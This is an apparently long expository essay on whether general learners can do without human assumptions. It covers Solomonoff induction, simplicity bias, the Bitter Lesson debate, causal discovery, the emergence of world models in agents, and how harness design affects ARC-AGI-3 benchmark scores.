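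Timilsina and colleagues avoided this problem by ruling out bell curves, but they also assumed that every measurement was a weighted sum of the factors. Without the second assumption, other distributions have the same problem, because one can stretch each factor's distribution into a bell curve, mix the factors as above, and undo the stretching. Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers any independent factors that vary continuously.

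They also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven collections of simple pictures, using six methods designed to separate such factors. The random starting weights and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some networks separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those networks without labels for the true factors.

This may matter less than it seems. The networks that separated the factors better didn't appear to need fewer examples to learn later tasks. And u and v are as good as size and brightness for predicting more photographs of the ball.

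### A general preference for simplicity

The main reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that the world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. In nearly all possible patterns for the 20 switches, the alarm behaves like a coin toss, but a real alarm would almost certainly follow a rule that somebody could write down.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real classification problems are similarly unusual. Arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor, so a neural network that gives the right labels high probabilities can be used to compress them. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two well-known collections of small photographs, the compressed labels and the compressed network together took up much less space than the labels alone. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much. So a learner might need only one assumption, that simple patterns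 are more likely than complicated ones.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the purest form of this idea. It considers every program that could have printed the data so far, and gives each one a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. For data x, the total weight is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, leaving out programs that only add unread bits to a shorter one. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

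Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. One is 20 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 24 bits long and prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the next digit is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. If it is 0, the longer program is ruled out.

This approach is attractive because it comes with a guarantee that covers every domain. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that, over data of any length, the total error of a weighted mixture of predictors exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is that predictor's starting weight. If a rule for predicting proteins takes 1,000 bits to write down, its weight is 2^(−1000), and not knowing the rule in advance adds at most 1,000 bits of error. That is very small compared with a database of several gigabytes.

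No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and no program could replace it. The proof goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. Suppose that some program P could eventually predict any sequence that a computer can generate. Someone could then write a second program that runs P at each step and prints whichever digit P gives the lower probability. P never gives the correct next digit of this sequence a probability above one half, so it fails to predict a sequence that a computer can generate.

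This proof means that every learner people can build has blind spots, but the sequence it uses is contrived, so it isn't a reason to expect failure on proteins or piano music. Researchers have proposed approximating Solomonoff induction by limiting how long each program may run, but Sterkenburg points out that any such approximation loses the universal guarantee that made Solomonoff induction attractive.

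### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a sequence that starts with ten zeros. In Python, a two-line program prints zeros forever, while printing ten zeros followed by endless ones takes about six lines. Solomonoff induction based on Python would therefore expect another zero. But someone could design a language in which a single short command prints ten zeros and then ones, while printing only zeros takes a longer program. Solomonoff induction based on that language would expect a one.

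Python seems the more natural choice, but the people who find it natural already expect the zeros to continue. The theory uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, in place of a language. Nobody has found an agreed way to decide which of these machines is natural.

Defenders of the theory reply that the choice stops mattering with enough data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice affects only short sequences, and that one can lengthen a short sequence by putting existing knowledge in front of it, even all of science. That remedy would defeat the proposal's purpose, because the learner is supposed to do without human scientific knowledge.

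Neth raises a different problem. The proof that different machines eventually agree applies only to the ideal version, which no computer can run. Approximations that can be run don't always come to agree.

Averaging over all the machines doesn't remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that this yields the same class of predictors as before, because somebody still has to decide how much weight each machine gets.

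The choice of machine can do lasting damage when the learner also acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a badly chosen machine can indefinitely bias AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions. For example, an agent that starts out nearly certain that opening a door leads to disaster will never open it, and so never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also depends on the choice of machine, because it weights environments by program length.

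The choice between two ordinary programming languages hardly matters for large effects in large datasets. It matters more for faint links between fields, such as the equation that springs and circuits share. Such a link saves only a few hundred bytes, and program lengths in the two languages could easily differ by more than that.

### Do networks favour simple patterns?

Something makes neural networks generalise, even though they don't search through programs. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and others gave image classifiers training pictures with random labels. The networks fitted the labels almost perfectly, so they could represent rules with no pattern at all. When trained on the real labels, the same networks also did well on new pictures. Many rules must have fitted the real training pictures equally well, and training usually arrived at one that also worked on new pictures.

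A popular explanation is that networks favour simple rules. Goldblum and colleagues tested this in three ways.

They began with tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They turned each row into a picture, with one pixel per column, and trained a small network designed for photographs to classify the rows. Such networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, which mean nothing here, but this one still did well on new rows. The researchers then calculated how much of this simplicity could account for. If a trained network compresses to K bits and has learned from n examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new examples exceeds its training error rate by at most

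√( (K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With 50,000 examples and a 1% chance of failure, the limit is about 8 percentage points for a network that compresses to 1,000 bits and about 26 for one that compresses to 10,000. For the tables, the limits were close to the error rates the researchers measured.

The second test used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i counts up from 0. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Larger versions of the model gave simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did.

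GPT-3 might have learned this preference from human writing, so the third test used untrained copies of GPT-2 with random weights. They still produced repetitive sequences, such as 0000000000 or 0101010101, far more often than chance would. Some of the preference therefore comes from the network's design. But repetition is a crude kind of simplicity, and a tendency to repeat digits wouldn't help a learner notice that springs and circuits follow the same equation.

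The training method can add to the preference. Many training methods penalise large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that this amounts to a strong preference for functions that short programs can compute. But a particular network may still be unable to run a short program. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the design behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input and so can't carry out many simple algorithms.

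A preference for simplicity also suits some domains better than others. Between its layers, a network passes each number through a fixed function called an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Earlier research found that ReLU is largely responsible for the preference. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let a program design the function instead. The program repeatedly trained networks from scratch, measured their errors on held-back examples and adjusted the function's shape to reduce those errors.

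The new functions were hardly better than ReLU at sorting images into categories. When the program started from ReLU, it found a smoother version much like one already in wide use. On 16 tables of data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that applies a series of tests to the columns. Networks with learned functions closed the gap by fitting more complicated rules. Predictions from a table may need to jump sharply, for instance if sales change abruptly between Saturday and Sunday, whereas similar photographs usually belong in the same category.

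Goldblum and colleagues found that a general preference for simplicity gave good results on tabular data, but a preference fitted to the domain gave better ones. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers settled on ReLU through years of trial and error on popular tasks such as image classification. If so, a design choice that looks neutral reflects some human experience with particular domains.

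The theoretical support for simplicity is also weaker than it looks. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distinguish between a simple set of candidate rules and a simple individual rule. Classical theorems show that a learner restricted to a small enough set of rules will do about as well on new data as on its training data. Networks can fit random labels, so their set of rules is too large for these theorems to apply. No comparable theorem shows that a simple individual rule will generalise better, unless one adds an assumption about the problem. For example, the formula above limits the error of a network that fits the data and compresses well, but doesn't guarantee that such a network exists.

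Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several reasons why simple rules might work anyway. The world might be simple, though they think this is too sweeping to explain much. The assumption might hold only in some domains, for different reasons in each. Or people might make the data simple, which is the possibility that matters most for the proposal. Scientists decide what to record, standardise their measurements and sort things into categories, and the resulting tables may have simple patterns partly because of that work. Internet text has had much less of this preparation.

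### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Every learner needs assumptions, but the best kind to build might still be one without human knowledge of particular domains. The best-known argument for this is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods based on human expertise.

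Deep Blue beat Kasparov through massive search when most computer chess researchers were trying to use human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, entrants who built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to entrants who used statistical methods and far more computation. Sutton argues that building in knowledge is tempting because it always helps at first, but that progress then levels off. He adds that this knowledge complicates a system, which makes it harder to use more computing power. He recommends building in only "meta-methods", or general ways of finding patterns, above all search and learning.

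This is good evidence that experts tend to overestimate the long-term value of their own knowledge, but weaker evidence for the proposal. In each of Sutton's examples, people had picked a single domain and a clear measure of success, and none involves transfer between fields. The winning methods also kept some assumptions. Sutton notes that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image.

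Language models complicate the lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from experience, by trying things and seeing what happens, to overtake them. Patel suggested that such a system could start from a language model. Sutton replied that this isn't bad in principle, but that in practice researchers who start with human knowledge have always become locked into it.

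English text is an awkward case for the proposal, which treats it as just another dataset. Text records what people know, already divided into human concepts, so a network that finds links between fields in text may be repeating links that people made first. Training on automata, which contain no such knowledge, made later learning faster, but the networks still had to learn English from billions of tokens of human writing.

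Chollet thinks that picturing the mind as a network with random weights repeats the mistake of early AI researchers, who pictured it as a mainframe computer, the machine they knew best. He rejects the idea of the mind as a blank slate, and thinks people learn new tasks quickly partly because they are born with some general knowledge. His ARC puzzles make that knowledge explicit. They assume an understanding of objects, goals, counting and basic geometry, but no language or specialised knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

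Sutton's essay lists space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries among the things researchers should stop trying to build into learning systems, so he and Chollet disagree about almost the same list. They disagree partly about efficiency. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term but expects cheaper computation to make it unnecessary, whereas Chollet's definition of intelligence penalises a system for needing a lot of data, even if the data are cheap.

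Chollet's argument is strongest as advice on measurement. If people already have these concepts when they start a puzzle and a machine doesn't, comparing their scores isn't a fair test of how well each learns. It doesn't follow that engineers must write the concepts in by hand, since a network might learn about objects from video and then use that knowledge on the puzzles, much as a child uses what evolution supplied.

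The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*, which argues that the human contribution to AI has only moved. People still design the network, choose how to train it, and collect and label the data. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without them. His main example is convolution, which people built in so that networks wouldn't have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought that learning this from data would make training take many times more computation.

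That example is less convincing now, because Goldblum and colleagues cite evidence that transformers, which don't have this assumption built in, can learn to handle such shifts even better than networks that do. Brooks's wider point still stands, because people also designed the transformer and assembled its training data. But one general design that works for text, images and proteins contains much less knowledge of each than three specialised designs would.

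### The choices that remain

Even a system that looks free of assumptions depends on many human choices. Experiments described in earlier sections show how much they can matter:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Which datasets to use | Adding text improved image classification only when the text was related in meaning to the images. |
| How to divide the data into tokens | Using one token per amino acid may have hidden the structure of proteins from a small network. |
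| The network's design | On unfamiliar molecules, the information left in the embeddings depended mostly on the design. |
| What training rewards | Vec2vec's training had to reward keeping similar texts similar, because otherwise its translations could have scrambled the meanings. |
| Which data to filter out | A gzip filter removed repetitive automata but kept noisy ones. |
| How to test the result | A first stage on brackets usually raised general benchmark scores but rarely improved grammar scores. |

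GeoWarP matches datasets without paired examples, but it also depends on these choices because it needs networks that people have already trained on each kind of data.

Software could take over several of the assumptions that people now build into a learner. The network's design is the easiest, because a program can try many designs and keep whichever does best on held-back examples. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that even if a program picks the best of 100 million designs using 20,000 held-back examples, there is a 99% chance that the winner's error rate on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error rate. Training that many networks would be impractical, but Teney and colleagues' work on activation functions shows that a more efficient search can work for one part of a design.

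Dividing the data into tokens can also be automatic. A program could train networks on the same protein sequences divided in several ways, and compare how many bits each network needs per amino acid. It is harder to avoid relying on people to represent proteins as amino acids in the first place. A protein file is a string of letters because biochemists discovered that proteins are chains of about 20 standard building blocks, and gave each one a letter. Neth similarly points out that, for Solomonoff induction, there are many ways to write something like the state of the stock market as a string of 0s and 1s. Software could start from the raw output of laboratory instruments instead, but people designed the instruments to measure what they thought was important.

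The choice of datasets is partly automatic. Su and colleagues' program used epiplexity to decide how much data to draw from each of 30 collections, with small gains. But people had assembled the collections, and a program can't select data from a field that nobody has recorded. Software could also compare filters or training objectives by training a network with each and seeing which network does best.

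All of this automation requires a score that defines "best", and choosing that score is the hardest step to automate. Total prediction error across every field would be dominated by whichever fields produced the most data, so a few million hours of sensor recordings would count for far more than all the piano music ever written. Giving each field equal weight means deciding whether chemistry is one field or twenty. Weighting fields by simplicity, as Legg and Hutter do with environments, again depends on the choice of programming language. A program could learn the weights, but it would need another score to judge them.

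AlphaZero could improve without human judgement because the rules of chess determine who has won. A learner looking for links between domains, such as proteins and piano music, has no such rules to determine which links are worth finding.

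## From correlations to causes and actions

A learner could find every regularity in its data and still not know what would happen if it acted. Suppose hospital records show that patients on a certain drug die more often. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. Either way, the link would hold up in new records, unlike a chance correlation, and a learner could use it to predict deaths. But to decide whether to give the drug, the learner would need to know which explanation was right. The objection to the proposal is that finding links between datasets, however many, doesn't supply this knowledge.

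### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) illustrates seeing with shoppers who are more likely to buy floss if they buy toothpaste. A shop can learn this from its receipts. A question about doing is what would happen to floss sales if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste. A question about imagining is whether a customer who bought floss would still have bought it if toothpaste had cost twice as much. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

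The shop could answer the second question by doubling the price in some branches, chosen at random. Even that might not answer the third. If half the customers buy floss at either price, the shop could not tell from the experiment whether the price makes no difference to anyone or whether the higher price attracts some customers and puts off just as many.

Two variables are enough to show the gap between seeing and doing. Suppose X and Y both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Perhaps X causes Y:

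Y = 0.6·X + noise

The noise is independent of X and has a variance of 0.64, which brings the variance of Y to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Or perhaps Y causes X:

X = 0.6·Y + noise

Both equations produce the same cloud of points. In both cases, Y averages 0.6 among records where X is 1, so a learner would predict Y from X equally well. Suppose someone sets X to 1. The average of Y moves to 0.6 if X causes Y, but stays at 0 if Y causes X or a hidden third variable causes both, just as moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather. More records wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same records.

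With further assumptions, a learner can sometimes tell from observations which of two variables causes the other. Let X be the roll of a die, and let Y be X plus 1 if a coin lands heads, and X otherwise. Whatever X is, Y has two equally likely values. But the spread of X depends on Y. If Y is 1, X must be 1, but if Y is 2, X could be 1 or 2. A learner that assumes the noise is added to the effect and is independent of the cause can therefore rule out Y causing X. The asymmetry disappears when the variables follow bell curves, which also prevented Timilsina and colleagues' method from recovering shared factors.

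A third variable can also help. If X and Z are independent but both correlate with Y, the simplest explanation is that X and Z both cause Y. That conclusion also requires assuming that there are no hidden variables.

### Relations that hold when conditions change

Data from several settings can reveal more about causes than data from one. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses the fact that a variable's relation to its direct causes stays the same when something else in the system changes.

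Suppose that in a second setting, something has raised the variance of X from 1 to 4 without directly affecting Y. If X causes Y, the best straight-line prediction of Y is still 0.6·X. If Y causes X, the extra variation in X is unrelated to Y, and the best prediction falls to 0.15·X. Data from the second setting can therefore distinguish the two explanations without a planned experiment.

The method tries every set of other variables as predictors of a chosen target. It keeps the sets for which both the prediction rule and the distribution of its errors are the same in every setting, then reports only the variables that appear in all of those sets. It works without information about what changed between settings. In data on yeast, for example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more after researchers had disabled other genes. But at a given activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the activity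 of YMR321C did not differ significantly between normal and altered cells. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

The settings have to differ in the right ways. If they are all identical and the variables follow bell curves, every set of predictors passes the test and the method identifies no causes. If a setting changes the target directly, even the true causes can fail it. The basic method also assumes that no hidden variable influences the target. When these conditions hold, the method rarely identifies a false cause, but it may miss many real ones.

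This method requires all the settings to record the same variables, so having data from many fields is not enough. It would work with hospital records from 20 countries, but not with proteins and piano music, which have no common target to predict. A learner would first have to establish which variables correspond, and GeoWarP often failed to do this even for datasets about the same things.

### Learning from other people's experiments

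Pearl has argued that a system trained only to fit observed data stays at the first level, whatever its training objective. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) replies that passively collected data can include experiments. For example, a scientific paper gives its readers the results of experiments they did not run.

A network learned only to imitate recordings of an expert at work on systems of five variables, A to E. The causal links changed from one system to the next. The expert set each variable in turn, watched the effects, and then chose the best action for raising a particular variable. In all the recordings, D had no effect on E.

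The researchers then let the network act for itself in systems where D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, detected the new link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than rules based on correlations did. It had learned a way of finding causes that worked for a cause it had never seen. But it had to run the experiments itself, because watching the new system wasn't enough.

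Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, on a text game in which it had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, and one of the three features never determined the reward in any of them. Chinchilla could still identify that feature when it determined the reward in the test game, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

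These systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the recordings showed an expert who already knew how to experiment. Scientific writing is a similar record of expert work on a much larger scale. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models learn real causal regularities from this writing because the writers understood the causes. This answers the objection that passive training can never help with causal questions, but it doesn't help a learner that is meant to work without human knowledge.

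It is also hard to tell causal reasoning from memory. Critics worry that language models are "causal parrots" that repeat facts from their training data. *CausaLab* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by having models investigate imaginary crystals governed by hidden equations that the models can't have read about.

### Choosing the right experiment

A system that can act can test its own explanations, but some tests can't distinguish between them. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object circling a fixed centre. The pull towards the centre might come from gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, or from a spring, whose pull grows with distance. With suitable units, both pulls equal 1 at a distance of 1. If the object starts there at a speed of 1, at right angles to the pull, it follows the same circle forever under either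 law. Even a perfect, endless recording of this motion can't show which law is at work.

Releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 distinguishes the two laws, because its inward acceleration would be 1/4 under gravity and 2 on the spring. After 0.4 units of time, the two predicted distances differ by about 0.138. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.1, one release identifies the right law about 75% of the time, and the average of ten releases more than 98% of the time. Another million measurements of the circle would still leave a 50% chance of picking the wrong law.

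Sometimes a system varies enough by itself for a program to recover its equations from measurements. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, tested two programs designed to do this on a simple model of the atmosphere that can settle down, cycle or behave chaotically, depending on one constant. When the model had settled into a steady state, neither program scored above 0.25 out of 1, even with 10,000 measurements. When it cycled widely or behaved chaotically, both scored at least 0.99 with about 2,100 measurements.

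In some recordings of a small cycle, an equation with none of the correct terms predicted new data perfectly. Testing a learner on held-back data exposes chance correlations, but it doesn't expose a wrong law if those data come from the same narrow range of conditions as the training data.

Language models that can run experiments still have trouble choosing good ones. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu and Peng, 2026) attributed 94.4% of the errors it could classify to experimental design when the hidden relationships were linear, and 84.5% when they were not. But some of these agents may not have needed better experiments, because in 80% of the linear cases with stored observations, they had already collected enough data to identify the direct causes but never made the calculation.

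Scores on such tests also need a baseline. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), a program that guessed causal links without looking at the data initially scored 23.6%. Reducing the number of links in the hidden systems lowered its score to 16.9%.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Two theorems show what an agent must have learned if it already performs well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that has to make a good decision as soon as its environment changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't make random decisions to see what happens. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent decides perfectly after every change of this general kind, one can work out from its decisions which variables cause which, and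 with what probabilities.

A simple bet shows how this can work. Suppose Y has a 0.8 probability of being 1 when X is set to 1, and the agent wins a prize for guessing Y correctly. Someone tells the agent that Y will be forced to 0 with probability q, and that otherwise X will be set to 1. The probability that Y is 1 is then 0.8·(1 − q). A perfect agent guesses 1 until this probability falls below one half, at q = 0.375. An observer who sees the agent switch there can recover the original probability by calculating 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. The observer can then repeat the bet with X set to 0 to find out whether X affects Y.

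The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must know what has changed, and cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe.
- Its decision must not affect the environment on which its reward depends. This rules out most robots, though Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to them.
- At least some changes must alter the best decision.
- The environment must not be one of the rare, finely balanced cases in which a cause never affects the best decision.

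An agent that makes small mistakes reveals an approximate causal model, which may leave out weak links.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A goal can involve up to n sub-goals in order. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then reveal the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

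√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 sub-goals and 0.024 for goals with 1,001.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the agent might have to try an action 100 times and choose whether to aim for a certain outcome at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the likelier option. Raising the threshold from 30 until the agent's choice flips shows roughly how often the action has that outcome.

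Agents that care only about the next state are exempt because they need to know which action is most likely to produce the state they want, but not how likely it is. Planning for new goals also requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. For example, if X and Y always change at the same time, an agent can plan by knowing how its actions affect the pair, without knowing whether X causes Y.

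Real agents don't perform well at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that they often succeed even when their model is completely wrong about parts of the world that don't matter to their tasks. Richens and colleagues partly anticipated this by testing agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but their choices still revealed the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

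Both theorems describe what someone could work out from an agent's behaviour. They don't establish that the agent consults a model when it plans, or explain how to train such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. For the variables with a correlation of 0.6, training on those records alone therefore can't ensure good decisions after someone changes X. The theorems make the objection more serious for a learner that only observes, because they show that broad competence requires causal knowledge that such a learner may be unable to get.

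### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Newton's law of gravitation is the kind of discovery that supporters of the proposal hope learning systems will make, since one equation covers planets, tides and falling apples. Kepler had already shown that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict planets' positions had also learned Newton's law.

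They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. If the network had learned Newton's law, this should have been easy, because the force F depends only on the two masses and the distance r between them:

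F ∝ m₁·m₂ / r²

The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to find the formula that best described them in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

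Unknown masses probably don't explain the network's failure. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so positions alone can't reveal it, but the fine-tuning data included the true force at two points on each test orbit, which should have been enough to make up for this. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the forces it predicted followed another nonsensical formula.

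Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why this happens. Networks trained to predict moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly but still got the set of legal next moves right. Training a network to predict the next item rewards it only for distinctions that affect that item.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The network started training with no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned their arrangement. As a result, it couldn't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

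Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. This improved the predictions, but a network given 100 earlier positions still learned Kepler's solution. Its internal numbers encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. When they gave the network only the last two positions, this reversed, and the force was encoded almost perfectly.

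The reason is that two positions are too few to fit an ellipse well, but enough to calculate the next step from the acceleration:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network limited to two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration, which comes from the force.

This reply shows that an ordinary network can represent Newtonian forces without anyone building in the law of gravity. But the limit of two positions is a human assumption, which Liu and colleagues chose because they knew the form of Newton's equations. They also had to know which quantities to look for inside the network. Finally, they tested whether a force can be read from the network's internal numbers, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses that force in a new task.

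The network that learned Kepler's ellipses made better predictions than the one that learned Newton's forces, which is harder to reconcile with the proposal. An automated search for the best design would compare the two by prediction error and choose the one that learned ellipses. The human assumption made the network worse at its training task but better at representing the law.

Building in more physics can help further. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (Wang and Priye, 2026) describes small networks that were given some general physical structure and learned the details of each system from data. These networks could predict what would happen under changed laws, such as a different strength of gravity. Networks of equal capacity without that structure did no better than chance.

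Data from more fields might have a similar effect without the human assumptions. Fitting ellipses works for one planet orbiting a sun, but not for tides or for three stars that pull on one another. A network that had to predict all of these might need fewer weights if it learned a single law of force. But a large network has enough weights to learn a separate shortcut for each, and Vafa and colleagues' network behaved as if it had several laws even though all its data were orbits. A direct test would be to train one network on orbits, tides and groups of stars, then check whether the forces it predicts follow the same formula in all three.

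## Does the result count as general intelligence?

Vafa and colleagues' network learned only from simulated orbits, whereas the broadest current AI systems have learned from text, images, code and mathematics on nearly every subject people write about. If connecting domains makes a learner generally capable, these systems have had the best chance so far of becoming so.

### Games with no stated rules

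Chollet's original ARC puzzles come with solved examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a harder test made up of simple turn-based games. On each turn, the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. Nobody tells it what the cells represent, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to work these out by experimenting and then plan. People have solved all the games, which use no language or specialised knowledge, only basic concepts like those behind the original puzzles.

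The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a system takes to finish each level, compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. This is a demanding standard, since OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored 48%. But the score covers only learning within the game. Chollet's definition of intelligence also adjusts for the prior knowledge and experience a system brings to a task, and ARC-AGI-3 does not deduct for these.

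In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score on ARC-AGI-3, at 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can remember. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When this history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

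OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and old material was summarised instead of dropped. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The 7.8% score came from a separate set of games, so it isn't comparable with either figure. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it uses one standard harness to keep comparisons between companies fair.

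In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With the second harness, the model took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

The foundation released its results for the year on 4 December, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the latest scores with the standard harness. The table sets them beside the highest official scores, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*:

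| Model | Standard harness | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness even affects which model looks best. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard one, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall.

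### Memory, tools and learned structure

GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both tests, so what it had learned in training can't explain the difference of 37 points. With the standard harness, the model kept losing track of its earlier reasoning and had to interpret the game afresh, and the scores at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that this caused the difference. Extra reasoning helped a lot only with that harness, where Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With OpenAI's harness, it scored at least 98.4% at both levels, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none.

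The low scores were therefore partly due to forgetting. But a memory feature contains no information about how any game works, so the ability to infer a rule from a few moves has to come from the weights. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, so better weights clearly helped.

A harness can also supply a method. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan by running it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.33%. Some of the increase came from giving games that scored below 80 a second run with more reasoning and keeping the better result. The model's weights did not change, but people had told it how to investigate an unfamiliar world, which is the kind of assumption the proposal aims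 to leave out.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on a competition leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics processor. The model tested guesses with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. The model was not trained on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in its files or its current context. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design choices.

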